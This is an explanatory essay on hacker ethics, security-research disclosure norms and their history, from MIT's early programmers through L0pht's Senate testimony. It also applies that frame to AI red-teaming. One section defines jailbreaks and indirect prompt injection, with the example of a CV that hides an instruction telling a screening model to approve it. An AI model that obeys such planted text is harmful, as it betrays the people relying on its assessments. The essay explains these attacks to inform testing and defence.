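# Hacker ethics and norms in security research and AI red-teaming

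## What a vulnerability, a red team, a jailbreak and a norm are

Hacker ethics are ideas about right conduct among people who explore, modify and break into computer systems. The word "hacker" has meant a playful programmer, an intruder and a paid security tester, and people in each role have had their own views of what a decent hacker does. Some of those views became customs in security research, the search for weaknesses in software so that somebody can fix them or at least know about them. These customs cover whom to tell about a weakness and when, whose permission researchers need, and how to handle money and credit. People who test AI models have since borrowed many of these customs and much of the vocabulary.

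Suppose a student logs in to her university's website to check her marks. The page's URL ends in a number. She changes a digit and sees another student's name, marks and home address. This took no skill, and nobody at the university had asked her to look. She could now try a few more numbers to see how far the problem goes, write to the university, tell the student newspaper, or close the browser and forget about it.

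Her position raises two questions that also apply to testing AI models. The first is who does adversarial testing, which means testing a system by behaving as an attacker might. She is an outsider with no training or contract, and many useful reports come from people like her. The second is what makes such testing legitimate, since an identity thief would type exactly the same keystrokes.

### Weaknesses, and the people who test for them

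The student has found a vulnerability, a weakness in a system that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers deal with vulnerability reports. Its *Vulnerability* defines the term as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The student's university never wrote down a rule against reading other students' pages by editing an address, but everyone there would agree that it isn't allowed. That makes the policy implicit, so the university can't reply that the software did only what its programmers built it to do.

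Official definitions of a vulnerability vary a good deal. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen. Several cover weaknesses in procedures as well as in software, so a reception desk that hands a visitor's badge to anyone who asks would count. Some also distinguish exploiting a weakness on purpose from triggering it by accident. If the student's first wrong digit was a slip, she triggered the weakness by accident. Typing a second number to see whether it happens again is exploiting it, however good her reasons, and most arguments about whether she did wrong will be about that second attempt.

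An exploit is the code or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. If the vulnerability is a bad latch on a gate, the exploit is pushing the gate open. IEEE's *Vulnerability* points out that a weakness does no harm by itself, because harm also requires someone able to use the weakness and a way to reach it. In the student's case, the two are so close that describing the vulnerability gives away the exploit. With other flaws, an expert may need weeks to work out the exploit from the vulnerability, so a researcher can warn the public about the weakness while withholding the exploit.

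Organisations can hire people to attack their systems and find weaknesses before real attackers do. In a penetration test, authorised testers mount a simulated attack on a system. "Simulated" can mislead, because although NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes testers as typically working "under specific constraints", one of the definitions there adds that they often launch real attacks on real systems and data, with the tools that actual attackers use. A tester may do the same things as a criminal attacker, but does them under an agreement made beforehand and within its limits.

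Some writers build that agreement into their vocabulary. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes penetration testers as "authorised" and ties hacking to "unauthorised access", the intruder sense of the word. Journalists use the word more loosely. *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), from the Washington news station WTOP, opens with "authorized hackers", meaning security testers. The student fits neither usage well, because she has no authorisation but doesn't want to steal or disrupt anything.

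A red team is a group that plays the adversary against a whole organisation. A shopkeeper who sends a friend to pose as a shoplifter is using a one-person red team, and she learns how her staff react as well as whether the alarm works. NIST's *red team* entry describes a group "authorized and organized" to imitate an attacker, in order to demonstrate what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, who form the Blue Team. Penetration testing and red-teaming overlap, and many people use the terms interchangeably, but they differ mostly in aim. Penetration testers try to get past a system's security features, while a red team acts out an opponent's whole campaign and so also tests the defenders.

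### From war games to computer networks

According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the US armed forces coined "red team" for the practice of assigning some of their own people to act as the enemy in war games. The team was red because the enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Rick Howard, on a podcast from the news outlet CyberWire, traces blue to the Prussian officers who invented the war game Kriegsspiel in the 1820s and wore blue uniforms, but he tells the story lightly and it is weak evidence. The practice may be much older than the name. Gillespie and colleagues cite Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red-teaming, for the example of the Devil's Advocate, an office that the Catholic Church set up in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

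One reason to give someone the job of playing the enemy is that analysts tend to assume an adversary shares their own values, perceptions and way of deciding. A University at Albany glossary (2019) calls this "mirror-imaging". A planner who has to win as the other side can't rely on that assumption for long. Military people call this change of sides "turning the map around", according to a review of Zenko's book from NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

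In 1999 and 2000, for example, the Joint Advanced Warfighting Program, a US defence research group, used an exercise to try out new ways of finding and striking mobile missiles of the kind an enemy might have around 2015. A Red Team developed and ran parts of that future missile force and worked out counters to the Blue Force's attacks (JAWP, 2001). The planners therefore had to test their ideas against an opponent who adapted rather than a fixed set of targets.

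The same way of thinking suited computers. Howard recounts that experts began to worry about abuse of the big shared machines of the 1960s soon after they came into use. By June 2001 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had published a paper on the readiness of defence networks, *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001). The triad consisted of red teaming and two kinds of vulnerability check. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the board defined red teams broadly enough to include devil's advocates and related roles. The NDU Press reviewer also found that Zenko used the term more broadly than most analysts did. So the term was loose well before anyone applied it to AI, where people now complain about that looseness.

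### AI models, safeguards and jailbreaks

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines an AI model as a program that processes an input, for example by predicting what comes next, sorting it into a category or producing new text. Most current models learn to do this from data, without a programmer writing the rules. The program that guesses the next word on a phone's keyboard is a small model. An AI system combines one or more models with the other parts of a usable product, such as a chat window and content filters. Testers need the distinction because a company may use the same model in several products with different filters, and a fault in the model can then show up in all of them.

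Safeguards, which the press often calls guardrails, are the refusals, filters and account controls that a developer puts around a model. For example, a homework assistant may refuse to write a threatening letter to a pupil's classmate. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. If the pupil words the request so that the assistant writes the letter anyway, the pupil has jailbroken it. Bengio and colleagues define jailbreaking more narrowly, as an attempt to get harmful content. But developers also configure models to refuse harmless things, such as chat about a competitor's products, and getting round one of those refusals is also called jailbreaking, though it is much less serious.

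Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though newcomers often confuse the two. A person who jailbreaks a model works on it directly. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that somebody else's AI system will read, and the system follows the text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides an instruction in his CV telling the model to approve it.

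David C argues that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should plan to limit the damage. After a long struggle, web developers largely beat SQL injection, a similar-looking attack on databases, because a database can keep instructions and data apart. A language model has no such separation inside it. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If David C is right, a researcher who reports a prompt injection flaw and waits for the fix before publishing may wait indefinitely.

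An "AI flaw" is any reportable defect in an AI system, including harmful or biased behaviour that is not a security vulnerability. Many flaws involve no attacker. For example, a careers chatbot that steers women towards nursing and men towards engineering has a serious flaw.

AI red-teaming is the deliberate search for harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour in a model or a product built on one. For example, a tester might try to get a bedtime-story generator to produce gore. Gillespie and colleagues reason that users will ask for vile things on purpose or stumble into them, so the red team tries to get there first. People disagree about how much else the term covers. NIST's older entry describes a red team as "authorized", while its *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry describes a structured testing effort "often" done in collaboration with the developers. The newer entry therefore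 treats permission as common rather than required, which leaves room for some testers who are not employees or contracted experts. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) also counts volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users among those doing the work.

### Norms, contracts and laws

A community norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, and that they enforce with praise, blame or exclusion. Queueing for a bus is the standard example. Nobody has to write or sign a norm, but enough people must share it that someone who jumps the queue knows why others object. Many norms among people who test AI models have not yet reached that stage. Gillespie and colleagues expect some current red-teaming arrangements to disappear and others to become accepted as "the way things are done".

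A contract binds only those who agree to it. For a tester, it is usually the terms of service accepted when opening an account, the rules of a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws), or a non-disclosure agreement. The company normally drafts the terms, and the tester can only accept or decline them. If the tester breaks them, the company can close the account, refuse to pay or sue. Prosecutors and courts enforce laws, which apply to everyone within a state's reach whether or not they agreed. Statutes on computer access, and the safe harbors that shield some research from them, differ between countries.

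The same act can fall under more than one of these. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees who red-team their own company's models may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaching "corporate norms" or binding non-disclosure agreements. They may lose their colleagues' goodwill for breaching the norms and be sued for breaching the agreements. Contract terms can also apply to academic exercises. Zhang and colleagues planned an exercise for a 2024 research workshop in which participants would try to elicit harmful behaviour from popular chatbots, and asked them to keep the chatbots' usage policies in mind.

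Suppose that before doing anything more, the student asks an experienced security researcher, reads the terms of use she accepted at enrolment, and calls a lawyer.

The researcher is relaxed about what she has done so far. He tells her that one more number is fine if she needs it to be sure, but that she should open no more records than the proof requires and keep no copies. He also tells her to write to the university privately and give it time to fix the site before she tells anyone else. He would think less of her if she walked away, because her fellow students' addresses would stay exposed.

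In this example, the terms of use forbid students to view any record but their own, with no exception for good intentions. On a plain reading, entering the second number breaches the terms, and the university may suspend her account. The terms don't cover whether she should report the problem.

The lawyer wants to know which country she is in. A court there might decide that a page open to any logged-in student was open to her, or that she had permission to view only her own record and that her motive is no defence. The lawyer advises her not to try the second number, and perhaps to let someone else send the report. The researcher would permit trying the second number, the terms forbid it, and the lawyer can't promise how a court would rule. The researcher considers reporting a duty, the terms leave it open, and the lawyer sees a risk in it.

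The answers can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the university runs a bug bounty that covers the records site and requires anyone who reports a flaw to keep it confidential permanently. The researcher now has permission for the second number, and very likely a better position in court, so the disagreement is about what she may publish. She thinks other universities ought to hear about the flaw because they may run the same software, but her contract forbids her to tell them, even if no statute does.

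Suppose instead that the university has replaced the web page with a chatbot, and the student asks it when her exams are and gets another student's marks. She typed an ordinary question and altered no address, so it is hard to call this a breach of the terms or an intrusion. But the researcher can offer her less help than before. If the cause is the kind of confusion that David C describes, there may be no complete repair, so the researcher can't confidently tell her to wait for one.

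## What "hacker" has meant, and the ethic attached to each meaning

The experienced researcher who advised the student might well call himself a hacker, as might a thief who copied her classmates' addresses or a retired programmer who never entered a computer uninvited. All three would be using the word correctly, because it has gained these meanings over nearly seventy years.

### How one word came to cover programmers, intruders and testers

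The computing sense began among students in the Tech Model Railroad Club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, by the journalist Steven Levy (1984), describes members who cared less about the miniature trains than about the telephone relays under the table that controlled them. In the club's slang, a hack was a project done partly for pleasure, and it had to show "innovation, style, and technical virtuosity". The keenest members proudly called themselves hackers.

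Around 1959 they found the TX-0, a computer that let one person sit at the controls and change a program while it ran. They used it after midnight, in the hours nobody else wanted. One of them, Peter Samson, spent a night on a program that converted ordinary numbers into Roman numerals. The professor who had introduced the club to the machine admired the program and asked why anyone would want to do that. *The Early Hackers*, a history by someone who joined this culture in 1977, follows the club's members into MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Their slang and habits spread from there to other universities over the ARPAnet, a network that the US Defense Department built.

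By the 1980s, some teenagers who explored other people's computers over the telephone were also calling themselves hackers. *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems* (Denning, 1990) quotes a German hacker known as Pengo, who couldn't afford a computer, found the ones he could legally use boring, and didn't want to wait until university for better ones. Hackers like him met on bulletin boards, message systems that users dialled into. Many read *Phrack*, an online magazine that started in 1985. *Building Hacker Collective Identity One Text Phile at a Time* (Lunceford, 2009) argues that *Phrack* was above all a work of rhetoric. Its readers came for illicit technical information and also got a shared picture of what a hacker was.

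Newspapers gave a more alarming picture of hackers. After a hacker copied a text file about the 911 emergency service from the telephone company BellSouth, headlines announced that hackers had broken into the 911 system and were interfering with calls. Denning writes that they had not broken in. Prosecutors charged Craig Neidorf, a *Phrack* editor who had passed on the file. He faced up to 65 years in prison, but the government dropped all charges within a week of the trial's start. Denning also reports a guess by the researchers Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce that press stories and the film *WarGames* led US states to extend their computer crime laws to intruders who meant no harm.

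Security testing was just emerging as a role for hackers when Denning was writing. She mentions a consulting firm that had employed hackers on several assignments and praised their work, and several hackers told her they would like to break into systems legally, for a living. People later sorted hackers into white, grey and black hats, based on whether they had permission and what they intended.

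These senses overlapped from the start, because Levy's programmers also engaged in unauthorised access. Peter Deutsch, who became a regular at the TX-0, ran his first program at twelve by booking computer time under an operator's name. Another MIT hacker, Stewart Nelson, connected a computer to the telephone system to hack that as well.

### The failed campaign for "cracker"

Many programmers resented sharing their name with intruders. In 1984 Richard Stallman, an MIT programmer who founded the Free Software Foundation, proposed "cracker" for people who break security, which would have left "hacker" with its older, friendlier meaning. Denning concedes that "cracker" may be more accurate, but she kept "hacker" because the people she was writing about called themselves hackers. Eugene Spafford also kept "hacker" in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (1990). He knew it had once been a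 compliment, but he followed the press and the public, who by then used it for intruders.

The press may have spread the malicious sense of "hacker", but did not invent it. The programmer subculture's own *Hacker's Dictionary* of 1983, with Stallman among its authors, already gave "a malicious or inquisitive meddler" as one meaning of the word. *What is a hacker?*, a page by members of that subculture, understates the programmers' part by blaming the intruder sense on "some strange misunderstanding", probably in articles of the 1980s.

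"Cracker" was ambiguous too. Steven Mizrach, in *Is there a Hacker Ethic for 90s Hackers?*, notes that software pirates used "cracking" to mean removing copy protection. Some underground hackers adopted "cracker" only for intruders who destroyed data, whom they despised. Stallman had wanted to distinguish programmers from all intruders, but these hackers distinguished destructive intruders from harmless ones, whom they still called hackers. The programmers' slang dictionary added to the ambiguity with an entry on "benign" crackers.

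Some reference works, such as the encyclopedia entry *Hacker Ethics*, still call intruders crackers, but the word never replaced "hacker" in ordinary speech. It couldn't have ended the quarrel, because calling a harmless intruder a cracker doesn't settle whether he has done anything wrong.

### Levy's six tenets

Levy, a journalist, called the MIT programmers' values the hacker ethic and set them out as six tenets. By his account, the programmers silently agreed on these values and never issued a manifesto, so the list is his reconstruction, some twenty-five years later, of what a dozen or so young people took for granted.

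The first tenet is that access to computers, and to anything else that might teach people how the world works, "should be unlimited and total". Levy calls this the Hands-On Imperative. It permits people to open a machine, learn how it works and improve it without asking. In Levy's example, someone annoyed by a traffic light would be welcome, in a perfect hacker world, to take apart its control box and try to make it work better. The tenet forbids keeping equipment from people who want to learn, whatever its owner wants. When the railway club ran short of relays, a few members calling themselves the Midnight Requisitioning Committee waited until dark and helped themselves to MIT's supplies. Levy says they were scrupulously honest in other matters, but hardly any of them thought of this as stealing, which he calls "a willful blindness".

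The second and most famous tenet is "All information should be free." Around the TX-0, information mostly meant programs. The machine came with almost no software, so people wrote tools and left them in a drawer by the console, where anyone could take them, read them and improve them. The tenet permits copying and changing other people's code and forbids hoarding it. As Denning points out, the computers were research machines and the information was about software and systems. By the time hackers were repeating the slogan in the 1980s, computers held credit files and medical records.

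Third, hackers should mistrust authority and promote decentralization. Levy has in mind the operators of MIT's large IBM computer, who took in punched cards, handed back results hours or days later and let almost nobody touch the machine. Under this tenet, a programmer may ignore rules that only protect somebody's rank, and may not set up a gatekeeper between people and computers. Samson once took revenge on a strict night operator by showing him a smashed circuit board from a junk shop and letting him believe it had come out of the IBM. The tenet's weakness is that a rule can look pointless to the person it obstructs and still protect somebody else. The IBM cost several million dollars, and other people were waiting for their results.

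Under the fourth, people should judge hackers by their hacking and ignore "bogus criteria such as degrees, age, race, or position". The twelve-year-old Deutsch could therefore correct graduate students' programs, and the other hackers weren't supposed to send him away because of his age. Levy doubts that kindness had much to do with it, since hackers mainly cared about who could write programs worth admiring. His 1984 list of criteria doesn't mention sex, but Mizrach's later paraphrase does.

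The fifth tenet, that people can create art and beauty on a computer, justified long hours on work with no practical use. The hackers once competed to write the shortest routine for printing decimal numbers, and were stuck at about fifty instructions until a hacker named Jenson posted a version with forty-six on the bulletin board. It is hard to say what this tenet forbids, apart from clumsy code, and it could conflict with the second. Samson refused to explain his programs in comments. One that circulated widely had hundreds of instructions and a single cryptic note, so it was hard to follow even though anyone was free to read it.

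The last one, that computers can change your life for the better, is more a belief than a rule, because it encourages enthusiasm without forbidding anything. Mizrach observes that Levy could have added, but didn't, a companion rule that it is wrong to use computers to make people's lives worse.

None of the six tenets requires a hacker to avoid damage, respect privacy or report a weakness. The TX-0 hackers needed such rules less because they shared a machine and knew one another. Intruders who adopted the tenets in the 1980s were strangers on other people's computers and had to work out the missing rules themselves.

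### The Mentor's manifesto

*The Conscience of a Hacker*, the underground's best-known statement of its values, contains none of those rules either. A hacker who called himself The Mentor (1986) wrote it on 8 January, shortly after his arrest, and *Phrack* published it in its seventh issue. It describes a clever, bored schoolboy who finds a computer, then a telephone connection, then a bulletin board full of people like himself. When he gets there he thinks, "This is where I belong", the same words Levy uses for what Deutsch felt on finding a discarded programming manual.

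Like Levy's programmers, The Mentor prizes curiosity, scorns the adults in charge and says hackers judge people by "what they say and think, not what they look like". He differs from them on property, defending the use of telephone service without paying by arguing that it would be "dirt-cheap" if profiteers didn't run it. Levy's hackers got their computer time free and rarely had to argue about who should pay. They also admired people for the programs they wrote and shared, whereas The Mentor describes hackers exploring and learning but never mentions anything they have built.

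He accepts the word "criminal" but says his crime is "that of curiosity." This is good rhetoric but a weak argument, because curiosity only explains why someone enters a system, and the owner objects to the entry itself. He also complains that the people who call hackers criminals build atomic bombs and wage wars. That may show that they are hypocrites, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about hackers. Readers of Schneier on Security's *1980s Hacker Manifesto* (2026) were still arguing with him in January 2026. One replied that people must be judged by their actions alone, then admitted that it was silly to argue with a forty-year-old text.

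Some hackers may lack a sense of ethics partly because they are young. In *Computer Hacking and Ethics*, a paper written for a panel on hacking, the teacher Brian Harvey stresses that a sense of ethics takes time to develop. He quotes a witness at a 1983 hearing who, when asked at what point he had questioned the ethics of his actions, answered, "Once the FBI knocked on the door."

The Mentor later wrote rules for hackers, in a guide for novices that he produced with the hacker group Legion of Doom in about 1989. Mizrach quotes from the guide, whose first rule is not to damage any system intentionally. The second is not to alter system files, except those a hacker needs to alter to escape detection and get back in later. These rules therefore allowed a hacker to falsify a company's records of who had visited its computer.

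### Whether a harmless break-in is wrong

The hardest case for all these codes is an intruder who really leaves everything as he found it. Denning and Spafford approached this case from opposing positions.

In late 1989 the editor of a hacker magazine, who used the name Frank Drake, asked to interview Denning, who worked on security at the Digital Equipment Corporation. She agreed in the hope of discouraging break-ins, and his questions about privacy and government control of encryption surprised her. She then interviewed him and also talked with nine hackers aged 17 to 28. All the hackers she spoke with condemned malicious damage, and one wrote that disabling the delete command was among the first things he did on a new system. Denning calls her study informal. Stallman had put her in contact with hackers, so she may have heard mainly from the more thoughtful ones. She says she neither approves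 nor disapproves of what they do, but she recommends that security professionals work with them.

In a paper published in 1992, Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, argues that break-ins are wrong even when they damage nothing. He judges an act by whether it would be sensible for everyone to do it rather than by its results, partly because nobody knows the results in advance. He writes that if a government beheaded a hundred randomly chosen smokers on live television, hundreds of thousands of others might quit, but nearly everyone would still call the killings immoral.

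He allows an exception for emergencies. If a patient will die without medical data on a locked computer and nobody can find an authorised user, breaking in may be the better course. In the abstract he calls break-ins ethical in such extreme cases, but in the body of the paper he says that the act stays unethical and only prevents a greater wrong. His test also depends on results more than he suggests, because universal break-ins would be unacceptable largely for the harm they would do.

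The hackers Denning met would have offered several defenses of an intruder who got into a company's computer, read some files, changed nothing and then wrote to the manager to explain how he got in.

Richard Pethia of CERT told Denning that his team seldom saw malicious damage, but that break-ins still caused disruption. The manager has only the intruder's word that nothing has changed, so CERT advised sites to reload their software from backups and change every password. Even an honest letter from the intruder creates this work. The intruder can answer that the hole was already there and someone worse may have used it, so the manager needed to check anyway. That is a fair point about earlier visitors, but somebody still has to check what this intruder did. Spafford adds that people who are learning their way around a system can't know everything their actions do to it, so "I changed nothing"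 may be an honest mistake.

Hackers told Denning that the usual comparison of computer intrusion with burglary is unfair, since a burglar's victim loses the stolen goods while the owner of a copied file still has it. This is a good answer to a charge of theft, but it doesn't address the invasion of privacy. The same hackers thought it wrong to read confidential information about individuals, yet an intruder often can't tell what a file contains until he opens it.

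Spafford objects more broadly that if all information were free, nobody could keep medical records private or stop strangers from altering bank balances. That refutes the slogan taken literally, but the hackers in Denning's paper didn't take it literally. Neither did Stallman, whom Spafford names as a believer. He told Denning that he meant "generally useful information", not credit card numbers or confidential details about people.

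Spafford rejects what looks like the intruder's best defence, the letter to the manager, because people can report a weakness without exploiting it. Nobody, he says, sets fire to a shopping centre to draw attention to a fire hazard. He cites Robert T. Morris, who in November 1988 released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which overloaded much of the early internet. A month earlier, Morris had disclosed a flaw in a file transfer program, and an official fix was ready within weeks, so Spafford argues that experts would have listened to him about other flaws too.

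But Morris already had a good name at several universities and companies. One of Denning's hackers, who had found a privileged account with no password, expected the owners to go to the FBI or the Secret Service if he told them. Spafford's example shows that a respected insider could get a hearing, but it is little evidence that an unknown teenager could. Even so, reporting a hole can justify only as much intrusion as the report requires. Once the intruder knew that the hole let him in, he could have written his letter without reading the files. The researcher who advised the student set much the same limit.

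A hacker who reads other people's files may say that he did it to learn. Spafford, speaking as a teacher, answers that browsing through files has almost nothing to do with a computing education, just as joyriding doesn't teach mechanical engineering. This is an overstatement, because Denning found hackers who ran study groups and knew a great deal about networks and operating systems. A better reply is that nobody needs a stranger's computer to learn about computing. Denning reports that between 1979 and 1982, Harvey let students at a Massachusetts high school administer a powerful machine. Students with the skill to steal passwords had a reason not to, because they wanted their classmates' trust and the full control of the system that came with it.

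Some hackers also argued that idle machines were going to waste. Spafford answers that owners keep spare capacity for sudden surges of work, and that leaving a car parked doesn't invite anyone to drive it. This part of the argument hardly matters if the intruder only read a few files.

The remaining premise is that entering without permission isn't wrong in itself. Spafford thinks it is, whatever the intruder does next, while hackers in Denning's paper thought the wrong lay in what the intruder does once inside. More facts about damage won't settle this, because they disagree about whether an owner's refusal counts when ignoring it does the owner little harm.

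Denning suggested a way around the problem. She asked some of the hackers whether they would take part if managers invited them to break in and leave a "calling card" with their name, telephone number and method, in exchange for recognition and points. Most were interested, though one who was supporting himself said he would rather have money. With such an invitation, a hacker who did the same things would no longer be trespassing. Without one, Spafford has the stronger argument about the files, and Denning's hackers have a real grievance about what happens to people who write the letter.

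### One ethic or several

Spafford wanted computing professionals to decide these questions as a community and then "present them to society as a whole" (reproduced by Elon University). That assumes hackers and their critics can agree on a code, and it is not clear that hackers can agree on one even among themselves.

Mizrach collected 29 texts from the computer underground of the 1980s and 1990s and marked each passage that expressed one of Levy's tenets or a newer principle. The texts included The Mentor's manifesto, pirates' newsletters and an online conference that *Harper's* magazine had helped to host. The newer principles filled several gaps in Levy's list: hackers should do no harm, protect privacy, share what they find, leave no traces and help owners fix weak security. They should also never inform on one another, and anyone who did could expect contempt or exclusion.

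Fifteen of the 29 texts contained both old and new principles, but only three had them in the same passage. Mizrach concludes that the 1990s hackers had inherited much of the old ethic, which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. He calls the overlap statistically significant without reporting a test. He also chose the texts himself, partly by searching for the phrase "hacker ethic", and people who use that phrase have probably heard of Levy's list. The study does show that some intruders knew the programmers' values and used them to explain themselves, but it can't show how many did or whether they behaved accordingly.

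Mizrach notes that the newer principles also conflict. A hacker who protects privacy has accepted that some information should not be free, and one who leaves no traces must keep secrets. Leaving no traces also conflicts with doing no harm, because wiping the record of a visit alters somebody's data.

The older ethic may have been less distinctive than Levy's title suggests. He wrote as an admirer and mostly shows the MIT hackers as they saw themselves. In the 1950s, programmers everywhere had to fit their work into tiny memories, and many took pride in it. MIT's students were unusual in having a spare computer to play with, the TX-0, which a military laboratory had sent over on long-term loan. Although the first hackers mistrusted authority, they depended on rich institutions that were patient with them. On the ARPAnet, according to *The Early Hackers*, the Pentagon's research agency deliberately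 ignored unauthorised uses because it wanted to attract bright young people into computing.

In *Hacker Practice* (2008), the anthropologists Gabriella Coleman and Alex Golub distinguish three overlapping "moral genres", or ways in which hackers express moral commitments, instead of looking for a single code. They open with a remark by a hacker called Acid Phreak: "There is no one hacker ethic. Everyone has his own." They object to earlier writing that portrayed hackers as either sinister young men or utopian visionaries. Their account explains more than Levy's list can, including how Stallman and The Mentor could both care about freedom and yet disagree about whether to break into systems.

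The genres still share some values. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Hackers, Liberalism, and Pleasure* describes an underground that is drawn to "forbidden fruit" and gets most of the press coverage, but it also finds that hackers of many kinds appeal to free speech, privacy, merit and the individual. People who share these familiar liberal values still disagree about many other things. *From Internet Farming to Weapons of the Geek* lists anarchists, socialists, liberals and libertarians among the politically active hackers of more recent years.

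Three hackers could therefore read the intruder's letter to the manager, sincerely invoke the hacker ethic, and respond differently. A free software programmer might ask why users couldn't inspect the faulty program and repair it themselves. A member of the 1980s underground who believed in leaving no traces would think it was foolish to write the letter at all, and a security tester would want to know who had hired the intruder.

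## How hackers became security professionals

Several of the intruders Denning interviewed around 1990 wanted to be paid to break into systems legally, but few employers would have hired them. About a decade later, companies were eager to recruit such people. Goerzen and Coleman trace this change in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), using dozens of interviews and archival material from the 1990s. In their account, hackers earned trust by publishing vulnerabilities openly, in ways that other technical people came to accept. Hackers also used publicity stunts, journalists and the labels white, grey and black hat to shape their public image.

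The interviewees included a member of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, and a lawyer who had defended hackers. Such people have reasons to remember the hackers as being in the right, so surviving messages and testimony from the time are better evidence of what each side claimed.

### Bugtraq and the security researcher

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list about security holes, on 5 November 1993. CERT already published advisories, but its staff processed each report first and sometimes removed details, which could leave administrators with only a vague warning. Bugtraq was open to anyone, and at first nobody checked the posts.

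*From subversives to CEOs*, a shortened version of Goerzen and Coleman's report, describes the first exchange in the list's archive. A hacker called Peter Shipley posted about a recent CERT advisory. Brian Bartholomew, a mathematician at the University of Florida, thanked him for giving exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". Bartholomew could judge the post by whether it was useful, without asking how Shipley had learned about such things. This was close to Levy's tenet about judging people by their hacking, except that the judges now included people with respectable jobs. Subscribers with NASA addresses were soon talking to others at domains such as crimelab.com.

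Goerzen and Coleman call the list a "trading zone". Administrators got details they could use to check their own machines, and hackers reached an audience whose opinion an employer might respect. "Security researcher" became a convenient name for anyone who took part, whether they came from academia, system administration or the hacker underground.

The list also had rules. Chasin told subscribers in his welcome message that it was for recognising and preventing security holes, and that breaking into systems was off topic. In June 1995 he began moderating posts because of what he called "the ridiculous amount of noise". In later years, moderation also helped keep out exploit code with hidden malicious functions and stolen credit card numbers, a kind of victims' data that even people who wanted to publish everything about a weakness could agree not to publish.

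As security jobs appeared, some hackers gave up their handles, the invented names they used online. One told Goerzen and Coleman that he had known early on that he wanted to work in the industry and claim his achievements as his own. A handle that makes an intruder harder for the police to find also makes an applicant's record harder for an employer to check. The change was gradual, and some of the best-known hackers of the 1990s still used their handles when they testified before the US Senate in 1998.

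### The campaign against Microsoft

Hackers on Bugtraq criticised many software companies, Microsoft most of all. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free software developer, released a tool that exposed a weakness in how Windows NT protected passwords. Microsoft was selling NT as a safer alternative to Unix, an older system that many universities and companies used. Microsoft denied that NT had a flaw and told customers to protect their administrator accounts. The advice was sensible, since the tool worked only for someone who already had administrator access, but most of the security community thought NT also had a flaw.

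That summer Al Walker, a hacker known as Hobbit, listed problems with Microsoft's products at the Black Hat security conference. Paul Leach, Microsoft's director of NT architecture, twice interrupted him from the audience. Soon afterwards, Microsoft employees quietly met Walker and two other critics in Las Vegas, and a Microsoft marketing director told a trade newspaper that "the hackers do a service." One of the critics, Yobie Benjamin, thought the meeting was a good first effort. Another, Peiter Zatko of L0pht, known as Mudge, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes.

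L0pht had started in 1992 in a Boston workspace. Fisher's *'We Got to Be Cool About This'* recounts that the wives of two founders made and sold hats there. The group's slogan was about making the theoretical practical, because software companies often dismissed reported flaws as merely theoretical. The group released L0phtCrack, a program that recovered Windows passwords. Its stated purpose was to help administrators whose users had forgotten their passwords, but it also showed how weak the protection was. Chris Wysopal, a member who used the name Weld Pond, told SecurityWeek that L0phtCrack would never have lasted fifteen years if Microsoft had fixed the problem within a few months.

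Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, went further with Back Orifice, a tool that let people with little skill control another person's Windows machine, with or without the owner's consent. When Microsoft objected, a member called Deth Veggie replied that the company wanted its customers to see hackers as the villains while it took no responsibility for selling "a digital sieve". Releasing the tool was effective publicity, but it also exposed Microsoft's customers to anyone who downloaded it before a remedy arrived. That risk is central to the argument over full disclosure.

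### L0pht goes to the Senate, and into business

Seven members of L0pht testified before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs on 19 May 1998 (*Weak Computer Security in Government*, 1998). When the chairman, Fred Thompson, asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable nationwide within thirty minutes, Zatko answered that one of them could.

Newspapers quoted that kind of claim, but the group spent much of its time on software makers' incentives. Zatko told the senators that companies often improved a product only after L0pht had published its findings, because ignoring a problem was cheaper. Wysopal compared them with Kryptonite, a bicycle lock maker that promised up to $1,000 to a customer whose locked bicycle was stolen. Software companies made no such promise. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist with 45 years' experience, had already told the committee that security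 was not part of the business model of the companies that supplied most personal computers. By inviting L0pht as well as Neumann, the senators treated hackers as expert witnesses, and they allowed them to testify under their handles.

Senator John Glenn asked whether L0pht was a business or a group of amateurs. Zatko said it was voluntary, that all the members had day jobs, and that they took consulting work when money was short. His own day job was breaking into companies' networks at their request. He had taught courses at a NASA laboratory and would soon teach at the National Security Agency. So some members were already security professionals, and the hearing mainly gave them public recognition. Glenn told them he regarded them as "the white hats in this whole thing". Joseph Lieberman compared them to Rachel Carson, who had warned the public about pesticides, and to Paul Revere.

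In 2000, L0pht merged with @stake, a new security firm that advertised the hackers on its payroll. Two years later, Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority. A L0pht member described the company's new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Microsoft hired Window Snyder, who came from the Boston hacker scene and had worked at @stake. She started BlueHat, a conference where hackers spoke to Microsoft's staff.

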